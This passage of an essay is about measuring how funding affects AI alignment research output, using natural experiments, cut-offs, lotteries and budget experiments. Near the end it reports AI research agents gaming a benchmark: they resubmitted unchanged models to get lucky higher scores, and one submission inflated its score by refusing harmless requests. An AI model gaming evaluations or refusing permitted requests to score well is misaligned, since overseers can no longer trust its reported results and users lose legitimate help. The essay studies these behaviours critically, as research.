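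There seems to be no study of how FTX's collapse affected research output. Yearly totals cannot isolate the effect, because ChatGPT came out less than three weeks after the bankruptcy and the laboratories that Open Philanthropy had funded in April 2022 were just starting work. The number of safety papers rose over the following year, but it might well have risen further with the lost grants.

A comparison of individual grantees would be far more promising. By November 2022, some had received all of their money, while others had been promised money but received none. If the timing of payment depended mainly on how quickly somebody completed the paperwork, the two groups should otherwise be alike. An evaluator could compare the papers each group produced over the next few years and how many of its members were still working on alignment.

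This would largely solve the problem of dose, because the collapse could take away an independent researcher's whole income, compared with perhaps a tenth of the field's resources. Suppose there were 30 grantees in each group, and those who kept their money wrote an average of four papers in two years, with a standard deviation of three. The difference between the groups would then have a standard error of about 0.8 papers, so the study could detect a loss of about one and a half papers per person, or just under 40 per cent. A loss that large is plausible for someone who had to find another job.

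Replacement grants would complicate the comparison, because Open Philanthropy presumably funded the projects it thought best. The evaluator should therefore keep everyone in their original group, including those who found other funding. The comparison would then measure the effect of losing promised money, net of any help people found afterwards, and would underestimate the effect of losing it with no replacement.

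Even a good result would apply mainly to small non-profits and independent researchers, who depend on grants, and little to teams inside AI companies, whose salaries never came from the Future Fund.

### When weak results drive the money away

Google DeepMind decided in 2025 to do less work on sparse autoencoders because of what the research had found. That makes this case almost the opposite of the FTX collapse, which cut funding for reasons unrelated to research findings.

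A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on another model's activations. A single number inside a language model usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts, so reading the numbers one by one is not very informative. The autoencoder translates each set of activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. In its simplest form, training minimises

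(reconstruction error)² + λ × (sum of the absolute values in the list)

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most of the list at zero. A larger λ gives a sparser list and usually a worse reconstruction. Researchers hoped each entry would stand for one concept people could recognise, such as a particular city or an attempt to deceive.

In March 2025 DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. The team had tested whether sparse autoencoders helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The hardest part was recognising kinds of harmful request that had not appeared in the training data. A tool that had found the true concept of harmfulness should have an advantage at this.

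A linear probe, a much simpler method than the autoencoders, takes a weighted sum of the original activations. It did almost perfectly even on the unfamiliar requests. Classifiers that used the autoencoder's list did noticeably worse, and training the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half of the gap. The team announced that it would make fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

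Disappointing results would have discouraged people from writing about sparse autoencoders even without the cut in staff, so an evaluator who found that DeepMind published fewer papers on them in 2026 could be wrong to blame the cut.

Arb Research's list for the year to November 2025 still included plenty of sparse coding outputs, although DeepMind had announced its change of direction four months into that period. Papers already in progress kept appearing. An evaluator who expected output to fall immediately would wrongly conclude that the staff had not mattered.

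The episode is more useful as evidence about how easily research results can be checked. Modern work on sparse autoencoders for language models took off in the autumn of 2023, and within about 18 months a leading team had found a test that the method failed and moved people to other work. Some interpretability results are evidently easy enough to check that a team can tell when a direction is disappointing. The team's verdict covered only a few practical tasks, though, and a method that is worse than a probe at detecting harmful requests can still help researchers find something they had not thought to look for.

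Agent foundations suffered a comparable loss in 2024, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute ended its programme in the field because its leaders no longer expected such research to succeed before far more capable AI arrived. This was a large shock for such a small subfield. The institute had no comparable test showing that its theorems did worse than something simpler on a particular task, so it had to rely on its leaders' judgement of how much time was left. Researchers who disagreed could continue the work elsewhere, with no result to prove them wrong.

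## Near-miss applicants, lotteries and set research budgets

A funder that rejects applicants unintentionally creates a comparison group. Some rejected applicants are almost as good as some accepted ones, so following both can show what effect the funding had, even if the funder chose the most promising work.

### How a cut-off helps

Suppose a funder scores applicants out of 100 and gives grants to everyone who gets 70 or more (the numbers are invented). Scores are spread evenly from 60 to 80. Among rejected applicants, expected output over the next five years rises from 4 papers at a score of 60 to 5 papers just below 70. Among funded applicants, it rises from 5.6 papers at 70 to 6.6 at 80.

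The average winner writes 6.1 papers and the average loser 4.5, a difference of 1.6. Most of that has nothing to do with the grant, because people with higher scores would have published more anyway. A regression discontinuity design removes this part. The evaluator fits one line to the losers and another to the winners, extends both to the cut-off, and measures the gap between them there, which is 5.6 − 5 = 0.6 papers. Both lines fit into one equation:

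papers = a + e × grant + s × (score − 70) + t × grant × (score − 70) + error

Here "grant" is 1 for winners and 0 for losers, s is the slope among losers, t allows winners to have a different slope, and e is the jump at the cut-off.

A simpler method is to compare the averages of people who scored between 69 and 71. In the example this gives 0.7, close to the true 0.6, but it uses only a tenth of the applicants. A wider band includes more people, but they are less alike.

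The comparison depends on the assumption that applicants just above the cut-off resemble those just below it in all respects except the grant. This is reasonable if scores are noisy, but it fails if reviewers know where the cut-off will fall and raise their favourites' scores to clear it. An evaluator can look for a suspicious number of scores just above the cut-off and check that the two groups had similar publication records before they applied.

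Funders don't always follow their own cut-offs. If 85 per cent of people just above the line get a grant, and so do 15 per cent of those just below it, crossing the line raises the chance of funding by 70 percentage points. If a grant leads to 0.6 more papers on average, the jump in papers at the line would be 0.42, and dividing that by 0.7 recovers the effect of 0.6.

Most calls for proposals in alignment research make poor natural experiments because the funder may have chosen a subfield, such as interpretability, that was already doing well. Comparing applicants just above and just below the funding line handles this problem well, since both groups work in the same subfield and have access to the same new models and tools.

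### What narrow winners gained

Jacob and Lefgren found that an NIH grant of about $1.7 million led to one extra paper over five years, a rise of only 7 per cent. They studied every application for a standard NIH research grant between 1980 and 2000. They think the effect was small because the market for research funding is competitive, so scientists who missed out on an NIH grant often found money elsewhere.

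If they are right, the extra paper cost less than $1.7 million. If losers replaced 80 per cent of what they would have received, for example, winners had only $340,000 more than losers, and the extra paper cost that much. An output elasticity of 0.3 would also predict the 7 per cent rise if winning increased a scientist's total resources by 25 per cent.

Counting only the applicant's own papers misses some of what a grant pays for. Researchers who looked at everyone involved in medical research grants found that the largest increase in papers came from studies not directly related to the grant, and that the lead researcher was often not a coauthor on them.

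Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied a Dutch programme that gives recent PhDs €250,000. It has a strict cut-off, with every winner scoring higher than every loser. They compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

| Later outcome | Just below the cut-off | Just above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
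| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Was a full professor in 2018 | 19% | 28% |

After eight years the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more in later grants, not counting the first one. This is the Matthew effect, in which early success brings more success. Part of the reason is that the losers applied less often. About a quarter of the narrow losers who applied for a mid-career grant won one. At that rate, if they had applied as often as the winners, about 15 per cent of all narrow losers would have won one, instead of 10 per cent. They would still have been 11 points behind the winners, so the rest of the gap must have a different cause. Bol and colleagues suggest that the earlier award impressed reviewers, or that winners had more time to write a good proposal.

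Yet publications and citations did not jump at the cut-off. The grants may still have helped research, since a gain of 7 per cent would be very hard to detect. If the standard deviation of output across scientists equals the mean, which is not unusual, detecting such a gain takes about 3,200 people in each group.

The career effects may also be smaller elsewhere. A later replication covered 14 programmes in Europe and North America. Near the cut-off, 20 per cent of funded applicants won a later grant, compared with 18 per cent of unfunded ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The replication also found no clear effect on citations to papers applicants wrote after first applying.

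The Dutch result is a warning for anyone evaluating an alignment fellowship. An award can determine who gets a career in research without visibly changing the research, so a study may find that a fellowship succeeded if it counts jobs but find no effect if it counts papers.

### Seventeen programmes and no comparison group

At least $70 million has gone into AI safety talent programmes, according to an evaluation specialist who audited 17 of them in 2026. She was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programmes. None of the 17 had published results for any comparison group or set its measures of success before a cohort began. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one gave a full cost per outcome. Programmes that discussed what participants would have done otherwise relied on the participants' own answers.

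BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has raised $35 million and reports that 25 per cent of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. The auditor could not find a definition of such a role, the number of graduates or the method behind the figure. The much poorer AI Safety Camp was the only programme to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. In the auditor's view, the richest organisations shared the least. A MATS staff member replied that the camp probably commissioned its assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that MATS has plenty of money and publishes a lot of data.

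The same person said that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results, so better evidence may exist than outsiders can see. The evidence its staff have described publicly is weaker. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of its capacity-building team, relies on first-principles arguments, surveys and conversations with people who now work on AI risk. Those people can describe what helped them, but not what happened to the rejected applicants.

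The auditor's proposal would cost little, partly because programmes already hold years of application scores. It would compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed, checking whether each was working full-time on AI safety eighteen months after the decision and whether they had published. Most of this information is on LinkedIn or in conference proceedings, so nobody would have to answer a survey. The programmes would need the applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data this way.

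She also had some evidence that rankings near the funding cutoff are close to arbitrary. A senior researcher rated the promise of 60 junior AI safety researchers and later rated them again. The average rating hardly changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 on a ten-point scale. If those changes were independent and roughly normal, two people first rated one point apart would swap places about 30 per cent of the time.

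In the Dutch study, outcomes like her first choice, a job, jumped, but outcomes like her second, publication, did not. A job is easier to observe than publication, but it is a less direct measure of whether alignment research advances.

A programme could also run this analysis privately and publish it only if the result was flattering. One reader of the audit suggested two inexpensive safeguards: publicly registering the outcomes and the analysis first, and having someone classify the outcomes without knowing who had got in.

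### Objections to the proposal

The MATS staff member pointed out that mentors, not MATS, choose the fellows. Mentors are unpaid, and the best will not work with people they did not pick. The auditor answered that a study of past cohorts would not require any mentor to take a fellow they had not chosen.

That deals with the practical worry, but a statistical problem remains. If mentors make the choice, there is no single score or cut-off, and an excellent applicant may be rejected because no mentor shares her interests. A better comparison would use each mentor's own ranking to compare the last person accepted with the first person refused. With 100 mentors, the summer 2026 cohort could supply up to 100 such pairs, minus those in which another mentor accepted the person refused. But mentors now average only 1.2 fellows each, so for many the last person accepted was also their first choice,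 and the runner-up may have been clearly weaker.

Another objection is that a few people may account for most of a programme's value. A commenter who works with ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps, thinks that the best three participants in a cohort of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined. A comparison at the cut-off would never include those top three. The auditor replied that outstanding applicants are the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may make the most difference for applicants near the cut-off.

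This is plausible, but there is no evidence for it, and a brilliant newcomer might equally gain the most from a good mentor. Marius Hobbhahn has told MATS that his organisation, Apollo Research, would not exist without the programme. If so, this one case could outweigh all the programme's effects on applicants near the cut-off. The auditor accepts that her design measures only a local effect. It would help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but not whether the programme should exist.

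The MATS staff member also said that the most important results appear 6 to 18 months after the programme, which is a long time for people who expect artificial general intelligence within a few years. That wait is already over for past cohorts such as summer 2024, whose fellows, and the applicants they narrowly beat, have had two years to produce results.

ML4Good published its own impact assessment after the audit appeared, and said it would aim to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

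### How many people it takes

The objection about small samples is harder to answer. Suppose that 50 per cent of rejected applicants publish something and the programme raises this to 60 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent standard, a study needs

people in each group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and 7.85 comes from the chosen standard and the chosen chance of success. The result is 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01, or about 385 people in each group.

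That assumes the two groups are alike to begin with. If the evaluator also has to fit lines to the scores, the effect of crossing the cut-off becomes hard to separate from the effect of a slightly higher score. With evenly spread scores and the cut-off in the middle, fitting the lines quadruples the required sample.

| Share who publish, without and with the programme | People per group, groups alike | People per group, fitting lines to scores |
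|---|---|---|
| 50% and 55% | About 1,560 | About 6,200 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 | About 1,540 |
| 50% and 70% | 91 | About 360 |
| 50% and 80% | 36 | About 140 |

No alignment programme is large enough on its own for a reliable comparison between the people it barely accepted and those it barely rejected, unless the effect is very large. LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time and ARENA about 30. If MATS compared the 30 weakest of its 120 summer fellows with 30 applicants who just missed, it could reliably detect a difference in outcomes only if it were about 32 percentage points or more.

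The auditor therefore wants programmes to pool their data. If they contributed the lowest-scoring fifth of the 2,000 to 2,500 fellows due to finish in 2026, and an equal number of near misses, each group would have 400 to 500 people, just enough for the simple comparison. The real number would be lower, because some people attend several programmes and some of those rejected by one get into another. Scores also mean different things across programmes and across rounds of the same programme, so each fellow should be compared with a near miss from the same round.

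Small grant competitions can reliably reveal only large effects. Saygitov (2014), in *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists*, followed 149 young Russian medical researchers who applied for a grant in 2007, of whom 24 won. A comparison of 24 winners with 125 unsuccessful applicants can reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, many times the gain that Jacob and Lefgren found.

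Researchers may mistake a non-significant result from an underpowered study for proof that a programme does not work. For example, a study with 60 people might estimate a gain of 10 points, give or take 25. The programme could be very good or harmful, so the result should not change a funder's mind much.

### Drawing lots

A lottery removes the need to compare applicants near a cut-off. The funder sets a standard, enters everyone who meets it into a draw, and funds the winners. Any difference between winners and losers before the award is then due to chance, and the result applies to everyone who met the standard, not just to those near the cut-off.

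Some research funders already award grants by lottery. New Zealand's Health Research Council has done so since 2013 for its explorer grants, which support unconventional ideas. Reviewers decide only whether each proposal is suitable, and a random draw then selects among the suitable ones. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany added a draw to one of its programmes in 2017, alongside a jury that picked its favourites. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots when reviewers can't separate proposals near the funding line, and the British Academy began a trial of random selection for its small grants in 2022.

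Applicants seem to tolerate lotteries. In a survey of people who had applied for New Zealand's explorer grants, 63 per cent thought a lottery acceptable for that scheme and 25 per cent did not. Only 40 per cent wanted one for other kinds of grant, while 37 per cent were opposed. The response rate was 39 per cent, and winners were keener than losers. Most respondents said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their application.

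These funders adopted lotteries mainly to save effort and treat applicants fairly, so the evidence from them is mostly about how acceptable lotteries are. It does not yet show how much research a grant to alignment researchers would produce. But the draws have created comparable groups of funded and unfunded applicants, and tracking the later work of both groups could help answer that question.

A reader of the audit proposed that MATS randomise one round among its best applicants. The staff member objected that slightly weaker fellows would waste the best mentors' time when every cohort matters. A lottery for only the last few places would reduce this problem. For example, MATS could fill 100 places as usual and choose the other 20 by lottery from the next 40 applicants, after each mentor had approved everyone the lottery might assign to her. The fellows would be about as good as before.

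The drawback is again the small sample size. With 20 winners and 20 losers per round, a programme would need 20 rounds to reach 385 in each group, which would take more than six years at three cohorts a year. Ten programmes doing the same would together need two rounds.

Another suggestion from the same discussion was to give a certificate to people who qualified but lost the draw. This was meant as a consolation, but it would also make the result more informative. If part of the benefit of MATS is that employers trust its selection, the certificate would give the losers that part too. Any remaining gap between winners and losers would come from the training, the money and the mentor.

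### Setting the budget of an AI researcher

Experimenters can set a research budget directly when AI agents do the research, because agents can start the same project repeatedly, while a scientist's career can't be rerun with a larger grant. The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, first published as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, comes closest to doing this in alignment research. Its title was later changed to include "well-characterized" failures, which is a fairer description of what the agents fixed.

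For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Every method they tried had the same computing budget, one GPU for about 30 minutes. Chen and colleagues report results by time spent, and the agents passed the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. But no group of runs received twice the computing budget of another, so the curves show the effect of letting agents work longer, which is not quite the same as the effect of a bigger budget.

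In the longest runs, the result depended heavily on when it was measured. Twelve agents, each with eight GPUs, spent a week trying to fix ten failures at once in an open model, and another twelve did the same with a larger model. The score below is out of 100 and reflects how much of the possible improvement the best method had achieved.

| Time since the start | GLM-4-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
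| 2 hours | 11.2 | 4.2 |
| 1 day | 17.1 | 20.2 |
| 3 days | 18.3 | 38.7 |
| 7 days | 21.6 | 38.7 |

On the smaller model, extending the runs from one day to seven raised the score by 26 per cent, an elasticity of about 0.12 with respect to time. On the larger model, the elasticity was about 0.6 between the first day and the third. After that it was zero, although the agents submitted another 112 methods. A funder could use these runs to support very different estimates of how much more resources improve results.

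The best score so far also can never fall, and it will rise by luck if the agents make enough attempts. In the main experiments, Chen and colleagues found 26 cases of agents exploiting this by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a higher score.

A proper budget experiment would be affordable, and an outside group could run it because Anthropic has released the software. At $4 an hour each, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, not counting the GPUs that train the models. Twenty runs at that size and twenty with twice as many agents would cost about $58,000. Repetition would be essential. Chen and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, such as the forum where agents shared results, but ran each version only once. They warn that repeated runs of the same version differed by more than the versions did from one another.

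### What the agents could not measure

Although the agents need a score to improve, these experiments do contain a small test of what happens when checking gets worse.

In the main experiments, agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once. Chen and colleagues also gave one team a single benchmark, which tested for prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing. The team's best method closed 70.9 per cent of the room for improvement on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks that the team had not worked on, the method closed 2 per cent of the room for improvement on one and made performance worse on the other (minus 11.9 per cent). Three larger teams working on jailbreaks each did well on their own benchmark, but on average their winning methods made almost no difference on benchmarks they had not seen.

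Agents working with several benchmarks produced methods that also helped on an unseen test, while similar work with only one benchmark produced a high score and little else, as the checkability explanation predicts. The experimenters varied the quality of the checking directly, instead of comparing subfields that differ in many other ways. The comparison is not exact, since the jailbreak teams had eight agents instead of five, and it concerns benchmarks rather than human judgement. Even so, it is more direct evidence on checkability than any funding shock in alignment has provided.

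Beyond some point, better leaderboard scores also brought little or no further improvement in behaviour. Chen and colleagues tested methods from different places on the leaderboard with Petri, an audit in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving. For prompt injection, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 8.7, a mid-ranked method 2.5 and the winner 2.1. For deception, the winner did no better than the mid-ranked method. They tested only four methods for each type of failure, and they leave open whether progress had stopped or only slowed.

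In the week-long run on the smaller model, one submission scored 48, more than twice the winner's score, partly by refusing harmless requests. The experimenters had expected this trick and had a rule against it, so they rejected the submission. Without that rule, they would have reported a much higher return on the same budget.

They could write the rule because they knew what to look for. If research contained the unnoticed errors that Bowkis and colleagues fear, anyone running a budget experiment would count that research as a success.

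### From a person to a subfield

All of these designs estimate the effect of resources on a person or a project. *The Effects of Research & Development Funding on Scientific Productivity*, a study of academic chemistry, describes Jacob and Lefgren's focus on the individual researcher as only one possible choice of unit. The individual researcher is the wrong unit for a funder who wants to know whether a subfield is short of money.

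Suppose 100 equally good people want to work in a subfield, and without a grant programme each would write 5 papers. A funder pays 50 of them, chosen by lottery. The winners write 6 papers each. The losers write 4, because the best mentors are busy with the winners. Comparing winners with losers in a perfect lottery study would show a gain of 2 papers per person, yet the subfield produces 500 papers with or without the programme.

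The comparison can also underestimate the effect of funding. Suppose each applicant would have written 5 papers without the grants. If the winners write 6 each and release a tool that lets the losers write 5.5, comparing the two groups gives a gain of half a paper per person. But the winners gained a whole paper each, the losers gained half a paper each, and the subfield has 75 more papers than it would have had.

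A lottery with 10,000 applicants would give a precise estimate, but it would be just as misleading, because winners and losers share the same mentors, jobs and tools.

A funder could instead draw lots among topics. Open Philanthropy, for example, could have randomly chosen ten of the 21 research areas in its 2025 call to open in the first year, opened the other eleven a year or two later, and compared the two groups' output before the second group opened. Chance would have decided which areas went first, so the order of funding would not have depended on their progress.

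If each area's output had a typical error of 14 per cent, as in the worked example for a subfield with 161 expected papers, the difference between the two groups would have a standard error of about 6 per cent. Doubling the resources of the first ten areas should raise their output by 23 per cent at an elasticity of 0.3, which would be easy to detect. But many of the 21 areas are small, and their output varies more. With a typical error of 30 per cent, the standard error would be about 13 per cent, and even the effect of a doubling might go undetected. Researchers could also move from the waiting areas to the funded ones, which would exaggerate the effect. The design would also delay funding for eleven areas that the funder already thought worth supporting.
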